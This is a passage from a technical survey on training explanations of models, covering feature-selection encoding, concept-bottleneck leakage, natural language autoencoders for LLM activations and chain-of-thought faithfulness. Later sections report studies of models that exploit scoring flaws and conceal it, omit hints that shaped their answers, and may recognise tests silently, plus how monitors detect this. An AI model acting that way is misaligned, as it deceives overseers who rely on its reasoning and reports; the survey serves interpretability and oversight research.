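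| Method | How the reader trained | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | on random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is the most useful comparison, because it uses the same optimisation method and length penalty as REAL-X but differs in how the reader trains. The L2X result is more extreme partly because the experiment used the smallest selection whose accuracy stayed within 5% of a full-image model's, which favours codes. L2X's original experiments used ten words or four image patches. A single pixel is also far from EVAL-X's training data, where random subsets contained about 392 of the 784 pixels on average. But no single pixel could distinguish ten digits, so an accurate score would be low anyway.

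The pattern was the same on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. When EVAL-X replaced the methods' own readers, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. This ranking measures plausibility, because the radiologists judged the X-rays and not the network.

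Co-trained selectors also tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Doctors treating chest pain measure troponin, a marker of heart damage. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can pick the scan or the X-ray and omit troponin, because the choice already reveals the troponin result to the reader. On three artificial datasets with such a switching feature, REAL-X selected it every time, while the other methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features, up to 10.7% of its selections compared with at most 1.6% for BASE-X.

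### A formal definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues concluded that training the reader separately eliminates the possibility of reading predictions from the choice of features. Later work shows that this is too strong. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding without reference to any reader. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ the values they take, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 when the selector picks exactly that set. The selector encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability,

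$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

A selection encodes if someone who already knows the values of the selected features would learn more about the label from being told that the selector chose them. In the film reviews, the selector's choice of "the" fully reveals the label, even though the word's presence gives no information about it. If a selection doesn't encode, the values that the user sees contain all the information it gives about the label.

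This definition covers codes that a person would not notice. Suppose a reviewer writes that their day was terrible and the film was not great. A selector could use "not great" to work out that the review is negative, then pick "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day, because it is a stronger sign of a negative review. A separately trained reader and a person would both still predict the right label from that word, so the high human accuracy in the L2X experiments doesn't rule out such codes.

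Puli and colleagues use an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, to show where EVAL-X fails. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0, so $c$ corresponds to troponin. The losses below follow from these probabilities and assume an ideal reader trained on random subsets.

| Selection | Does it encode? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit it points to | no | 0.47 bits |
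| only the bit that $c$ points to | yes | 0.64 bits |
| always $a$ | no | 0.88 bits |
| always $c$ | no | 1 bit |

Without a limit on length, the best selection includes $c$ and doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode when length is unlimited. But if the selector may pick only one bit, the best selection leaves out $c$ and encodes. A length penalty can have the same effect on REAL-X. Including $c$ reduces the loss by 0.17 bits, so if $\lambda$ is larger than that, the selector gets a lower total loss by leaving it out. Separate training therefore removes codes made of words that predict nothing, such as "the" and "a", but short selections can still encode.

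*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that such scores are easy to game in practice. The paper selects words from film reviews using nothing from the classifier except its predicted labels. One method, based on how strongly each word is associated with a label, passed EVAL-X at every length from 10 to 100 words, and a second passed from 50 words upwards. Passing meant that accuracy fell by no more than 10% compared with an ordinary reader.

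The 2024 paper instead measures the dependence in the definition directly, as the mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the selected values. In the three-bit example, this mutual information is 0.15 bits for the selection that hides $c$ and zero for the others. The resulting score, STRIPE-X, provably ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. Using it, Puli and colleagues found that a large language model's selections for a sentiment task encoded the label even when they prompted it for selections that didn't. Selections can therefore encode the label without a co-trained reader or any training on selections.

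### Scoring named concepts before the label

Only training determines how a selected word relates to the label. Concept bottleneck models restrict the explanation further, to scores for concepts that people named in advance. The explainer scores each concept, and the reader predicts the label from the scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained these models to grade the severity of arthritis on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. They also trained them to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

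The annotated concept values are reference explanations, so the same network can follow either route. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

- *Independent* training fits the explainer to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits the reader to predict labels from the annotated concepts.
- *Sequential* training fits the explainer in the same way, then fits the reader to the explainer's own scores.
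- *Joint* training fits both at once, with the loss $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$.

Errors in predicting the label change the explainer only in joint training. The comparison also includes a standard network trained on labels alone, the pure prediction route, and a measure of how well a linear model could recover the concepts from that network's activations. Errors for the knees are root mean squared errors on a grade from 0 to 3, and errors for the birds are percentages of wrong answers.

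| Training | Knees: label | Knees: concepts | Birds: label | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Labels only | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Training on labels alone gave by far the worst concepts on both tasks, so the label loss by itself did not lead the network to represent the radiologists' concepts cleanly. Adding the label loss to the concept loss made no difference to the knee grades. On the birds, it cut label errors by about four percentage points compared with sequential training and slightly improved the concepts. The concepts may have improved because the team used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species also gets its attributes right.

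Concept training can also reduce reliance on shortcuts like the hospital's marker. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background in the training photographs, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test photographs. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the three bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Species with different backgrounds share attributes such as wing colour, so the background predicts an attribute less well than it predicts a species.

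### Replacing a score with the true value

Low concept error doesn't show that the reader uses a score as its name suggests. A more direct test is to replace the score with the concept's true value and see whether the prediction improves. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the label error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its reader had been trained on true values.

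A joint knee model with too small a weight on the concepts ($\lambda = 0.01$) failed this test. Replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased its error, because the reader had learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts, and the correction removed it. Corrections also did not help the joint bird model, which had the same $\lambda$. They did help a version whose reader received probabilities instead of raw scores, but that version's label error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the version with raw scores.

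### Scores that carry more than their concept

Suppose an X-ray system gives "opacity" a score of 0.93 on films that show an opacity and the hospital's marker, and 0.91 on films that show an opacity without the marker. Both scores mean that an opacity is present, but a reader can use the difference to detect the marker. Encoding of this kind in concept scores is called *leakage*.

Joint training encourages concept scores to carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with only one concept and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The jointly trained models had a much lower label error than this predictor, which would be impossible if their scores carried only the concept. The independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as the predictor.

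Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage can occur even when labels never influence the explainer. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an explainer to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both was always "no", so the true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A reader trained afterwards on the explainer's scores predicted this with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

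The scores were informative because they reflect how close an image is to counting as a 4 or a 5, and some digits are closer than others. Even meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts. The amount of leakage also depended on the network and how it was trained, which may be why the one-concept test found little of it in sequential models.

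Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with a positive label when at least two were true. Given the true values of only two, a predictor can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because when those two differ, the label depends on the third. A joint model with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each score also contained information about the missing concept and could predict it with an AUC of about 0.75. Anyone reading the model's scores would have overestimated how much the two named concepts mattered.

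### Attempts to stop leakage

One possible fix is to give the model an extra, unnamed score for information that the listed concepts leave out. In the three-concept experiment, this score did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes learned information about the two named ones.

*Concept whitening* removes correlations between the scores during training. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", and could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others. Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other, and the predictor also received more detailed representations than the single summary values that the standard check examines. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising mutual information instead if the concepts are independent, but one score could still mix several hidden concepts.

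Rounding each score to yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 and limits each concept to one bit, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still captured more about the digits than they expected.

The choice of training scheme is still a compromise. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training best preserves the concepts' meaning, but notes that the reader trains on true values and then has to work with imperfect predictions. The paper favours sequential training, which avoids this mismatch and reduces leakage because the explainer trains without using the label. The digit experiment shows that some leakage remains under sequential training, even though the explainer is not rewarded for it.

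A simple way to look for information that the concept list still lacks is to train one reader on the raw scores and another on the rounded ones. If the first is clearly more accurate, the raw scores probably carry such information, and an expert can then try to add the missing concept or split an existing one into more precise parts.

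## Training text descriptions of a model's activations through reconstruction and prediction

Concept bottleneck models can report only concepts from a list that people wrote in advance. Free text has no such limit, but there are no reference descriptions of activations to train on. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) therefore learns from a prediction loss. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from those words, and training favours descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

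### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and applied them to three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, called the *target*.

The first copy is the explainer, or *verbalizer*. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the target's activation $h$ in place of one word's embedding. It outputs a description $z$, which consists of a few short snippets totalling fewer than 500 tokens.

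The second copy, the reader or *reconstructor*, has only the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last activation into a reconstruction, $R(z)$. The reconstructor never receives $h$ or the text that the target was processing, so its only information about this particular $h$ comes from the description.

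Both parts train to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, where $V$ is the verbalizer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

The developers scale the vectors to length 1, so only their direction matters. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

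where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA had one of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. FVE compares vectors, so a value of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true.

### A warm start on guessed explanations

Training is unstable if it starts from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose, because the loss does not penalize unreadable text if the activation can still be reconstructed from it.

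Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises each passage by listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the verbalizer to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into activations. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

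The warm start trains on explanations directly, using another model's guesses as the reference. Opus 4.5 was given the passage but not the activation, so its summaries describe what a model might be using, which may differ from what the target model used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### How the two parts learn together

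After the warm start, each training step samples descriptions for a batch of activations and updates both parts. The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. If $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \lVert h - R_\theta(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

Gradients cannot pass back through the words of a description, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

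$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

For the open models, the team used GRPO, a method that samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. Suppose four descriptions have squared errors of 0.12, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18. The average is 0.15, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. Each step treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, but over many steps the reconstructor and the model that writes the descriptions adapt to each other.

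A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h,z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(V(z \mid h)\,\|\,V_0(z \mid h)\big),$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a very small $\beta$, little prevents the two parts from developing a code. With a very large one, the verbalizer keeps imitating the guessed summaries.

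The FVE grew roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden encoding by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

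The team also built five tests from cases where they expected an activation to contain particular information, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model given the original text would probably score well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing stages of training than for showing that NLAs find something new.

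Steering gives stronger evidence, because it changes the target's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$ and added it to the target's activation:

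$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

In a second experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards some output, since each would respond to the same steering.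 The result is also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also helped researchers trace a model's behaviour to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

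A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed errors in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, and descriptions from an NLA for a later layer never mentioned the scoring errors. When the auditor could search only the pretraining texts, where the evidence was easy to find, the NLA did not help.

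### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the target's input, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true.

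Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could detect these inventions. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

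Claims about the target's internal state can't be checked against the text, so the team changed conditions that should affect that state. They were looking for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations and more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction.

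This suggests that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be artificial wording or benchmark formatting, so the results do not confirm that the state is a belief about being tested.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can be specific enough to pick out one activation from many and still be wrong about it. Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method and tested it on a pool of 1,000 activations. He generated a description of each activation, converted it back into a vector, and found that the nearest activation in the pool was the original in 95.7% of cases. But he says this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good, and the descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

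Šekrst and Geld illustrate the distinction with an invented example. A description might state that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. The loss doesn't measure what the activation does. If someone replaced the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would therefore change only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

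They read the deletion experiment in the same way. If the score measured truth, related and unrelated false claims should contribute equally little to it. The related ones contributed more, which fits a score that rewards closeness to the right region of activation space. True claims still contributed most, so the score partly tracks truth for claims about the text. The experiment included no claims about the activation's role.

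Denamganaï measured the problem in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He used the reconstructor to convert each candidate description into a vector, then scored the description by how closely the vector's direction matched the real activation's. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model change one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with guessing.

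The reconstructed activation is normally about 22 degrees from the true one. Making one claim in the description false increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. This is unlikely to be because the descriptions use a private code, since when an outside model rewrote them without changing their meaning, the median damage to the reconstruction was only 2.1% of the damage from substituting another activation's description.

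Denamganaï's test may exaggerate the failure because it assumes that the NLA's original description is true, and NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. If "trademark" was wrong, there was no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than "copyright". The test also covers only one NLA and only claims about the conversation, so results might be better or worse for claims about the model's plans or intentions.

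Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of the objection. They write that the loss doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming the resulting hypotheses by other methods, as they did in their case studies. They also argue that a verbalizer might report honestly even if the target model were deceptive, because its reward depends on conveying the whole activation. Šekrst and Geld answer that conveying the whole activation would identify it completely without explaining what it does.

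The advice to confirm hypotheses elsewhere is also hardest to follow for hidden goals, because researchers have no known answer to compare with. Activation oracles face the same difficulty. Šekrst and Geld propose testing a sample of claims about an activation's role. A developer would edit each claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, the developer can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Denamganaï instead proposes training the NLA to score true descriptions above closely matched false ones. Someone would have to supply the true descriptions, so this would add a form of optimising explanations directly.

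### Explaining a fine-tuned model with an old verbalizer

Developers who fine-tune the target could save a lot of computation by keeping its existing NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of a model but did not study it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests this transfer on four open models, using 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of each that hint at a secret word but conceal it. The table shows the average change in FVE compared with the original model.

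| Target | Prompts about the secret word | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The old NLA worked about as well or better for the three smaller models. For Llama, it lost a lot of accuracy, mostly on prompts about the secret word, where fine-tuning had moved the activations furthest. Testing only neutral prompts would have hidden most of this loss. How far the activations moved doesn't fully explain the loss, because Gemma-3-27B's activations also moved considerably with little effect on the FVE.

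Heavier training can make an old NLA useless. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was too bad at reconstructing the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to be usable on that model, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

Most of an activation may stay the same after fine-tuning, so FVE could remain stable even if the descriptions leave out what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, so NLAs can reveal new knowledge without retraining, as Karvonen and colleagues found with activation oracles.

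Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two NLAs further on such differences, keeping the reconstruction reward and adding a bonus when the description contained the right word. On models with secret words that were not in the training data, the share of descriptions containing the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

### Longer training does not always help

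In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks closer to real audits. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. One set of tests covered attributes that Qwen3-8B may represent but can't reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B guessed these attributes more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself under almost all of 32 prompt wordings. This partly addresses the worry that NLAs only repeat what a reader could get from the text. The advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

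Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, some kept rising, but scores for historical period and for naming the mathematical technique behind an answer fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces facts about period and technique with others that contribute more to reconstruction. Developers who use FVE alone to decide when to stop training may therefore end up with a verbalizer that explains less well.

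Longer training and changes in method barely changed scores on one test, in which the judge had to decide from an NLA description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a separate test, CHIVE, in which NLAs and similar tools did not improve predictions of how prompt edits would change behaviour.

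They propose four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, although the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This made the NLA better at reporting concepts that the experimenters had added at an early layer.
- It also receives a learned weighted average of activations from earlier positions, which improved guesses about when a text was written.
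- For the last 50 steps, a language model grades the description's claims against the text before the activation and four generated continuations of it. Its grade becomes part of the reward.
- Some training examples average the activations over up to 256 tokens, so that one description can cover a longer stretch of text.

Combining the first three changes gave better results than the original method on most tests. The third change substantially increased the share of true claims about the text. It grades the explanation itself, so the NLA no longer depends on a prediction loss alone. When Bazzani and Mossing instead used the grades throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vague. The grader also ignores claims that it can't check, including claims about the model's internal state, so it doesn't solve the problem that Šekrst and Geld raise.

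Averaging over many tokens lets NLAs run on long conversations with less compute, but can hide brief signals. As the window grew, the NLA found secret words less often, because they appeared mainly in the description of a single token. It more often found signs that the model had made something up, until the window became longer than the invented passage.

### Predicting text through a short list of concepts

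Reconstruction rewards preserving everything in an activation, whether or not it affects what the model does. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) replaces reconstruction with prediction. The explainer, called the *encoder*, turns each activation into a short list of active concepts. The reader, called the *decoder*, uses the list to predict text and later to answer questions about the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

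The encoder has 32,768 possible concepts, each a direction in activation space. For an activation $a$, it computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\right),$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them back into a vector that the decoder can process. The decoder is a copy of the target with a small set of trainable weights. It never receives the original activation, and the encoder never receives the question, so the concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

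The first stage of training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target processes the first two, the encoder receives the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\left(s_t \mid s_{<t},\ \text{concepts}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the third piece. Everything before the decoder's output is continuous apart from the choice of which concepts to keep, so gradients can train the encoder without reinforcement learning.

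This loss measures how well the text a person wrote next is predicted, rather than what the target would have written. A concept can therefore lower the loss by helping to predict web text, even if it has little influence on the target. Training on the target's own next-word probabilities instead gave similar but slightly worse results.

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumed about its user, such as marital status. The reference answers came from conversations where the target's replies consistently revealed the same assumption. They then tested the decoder on questions about gender and age, which were absent from this training data. If the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder was about as accurate as a version without the bottleneck. A decoder that used a frozen sparse autoencoder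 did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together seems to matter.

The concepts became easier to interpret with more training until around 100 million tokens, when they stopped improving. Huang and colleagues labelled the concepts automatically and scored the labels with a simulator, as researchers do for the features of sparse autoencoders. With less than 36 million tokens of training, the concepts scored higher than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same data. With more training, autoencoders that kept 50 features active scored higher than the concepts. Without an extra loss to revive unused concepts, nearly a third of them were permanently inactive by 72 million tokens.

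Huang and colleagues report that the system can detect attempts to bypass the target's safety training and expose its use of secret hints when asking the target directly does not. The concept list also lets a person inspect what the decoder used. In one case, the target refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. Concepts labelled as liability-related were active, which makes the decoder's answer more credible but doesn't show that liability caused the refusal.

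The labels can also miss the information a concept gives the decoder. For one question about a male user's gender, the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation. These concepts probably help the decoder because they correlate with men in general. A person who took the labels literally would conclude that the target was processing a name.

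## Rewarding written reasoning for correct answers or for what it reveals

Many current language models write a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. Readers often treat these steps as an explanation of the answer. But developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer alone, so training shapes the written reasoning only indirectly.

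### How a reward for answers reaches the reasoning

Write $c$ for the reasoning and $\hat{y}$ for the answer that follows it. In the simplest scheme, the reward $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gradient has the same form as the one for the word selector in the beer reviews:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, c)\big)\right].$$

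Rewarding a correct answer makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more likely. The same reward $r$ applies to every word of the reasoning, including parts that are false or had no effect on the answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, but this penalty doesn't check the reasoning either.

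Suppose a model answers an exam question twice, with a leaked answer key in the prompt. Both times it takes its answer from the key. One chain of thought mentions the key, while the other gives a textbook argument for the same answer. Both answers are correct, so both chains of thought receive a reward of 1.

Rewarding written reasoning for correct answers is the prediction route, with one model as both explainer and reader. The model still has the question when it answers, so the reasoning is not a bottleneck, and a high reward guarantees nothing about the reasoning alone. Training on answers could still help when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, because the model will be right more often if it writes steps that its answer depends on. On an easy question, it can be right whatever it writes first.

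### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

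The six kinds of hint in the prompts were the user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, example questions with a black square beside each correct option, an answer key in the metadata, leaked grading code, and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the hints the model used 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (2,064 tokens) than when it mentioned the hint (1,439 tokens).

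The Anthropic team also trained a model further with rewards for correct answers. Disclosure rose at first but soon levelled off, at 28% on MMLU (general exam questions) and 20% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored, and mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

These percentages vary greatly between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models the same six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them.

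The rates also depend on the judge. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project from Redwood Research, could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, disclosure was close to the published rate, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful. Young had earlier found that three automatic classifiers gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. The plateau is probably less sensitive to the choice of judge than the percentages are, because it comes from comparing stages of training under the same judge.

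The Redwood project also found that all 30 models it tested were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one. The median gap was 34 points, which fell to 19 when the project excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without the hint. A developer who tests only with wrong hints may overestimate how often a model discloses right ones.

### Conflicting results on answer training

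*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning was the strongest predictor of faithfulness among the models it tested. The paper measures faithfulness by how often the written steps are necessary for the answer. On sentiment questions, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had this training, scored 88% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.1%. DeepSeek's R1-32B scored 40% and V3.2 scored 11%. Grok and Gemini models did not fit the pattern, and two models from the same company can differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

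Comparisons that hold more of the model fixed are less encouraging. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that shared an architecture and most of their early training, and concluded that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tracked models that process both images and text during training that rewarded correct answers, and found that faithfulness, as judged by Qwen3-32B, generally declined.

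*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separately measures whether a model uses its reasoning to reach its answer and whether that reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer. Training that rewards only correct answers can raise accuracy without improving either property. The paper reports that either fine-tuning on a small set of expert reasoning or adding both measures to the reward remedies this.

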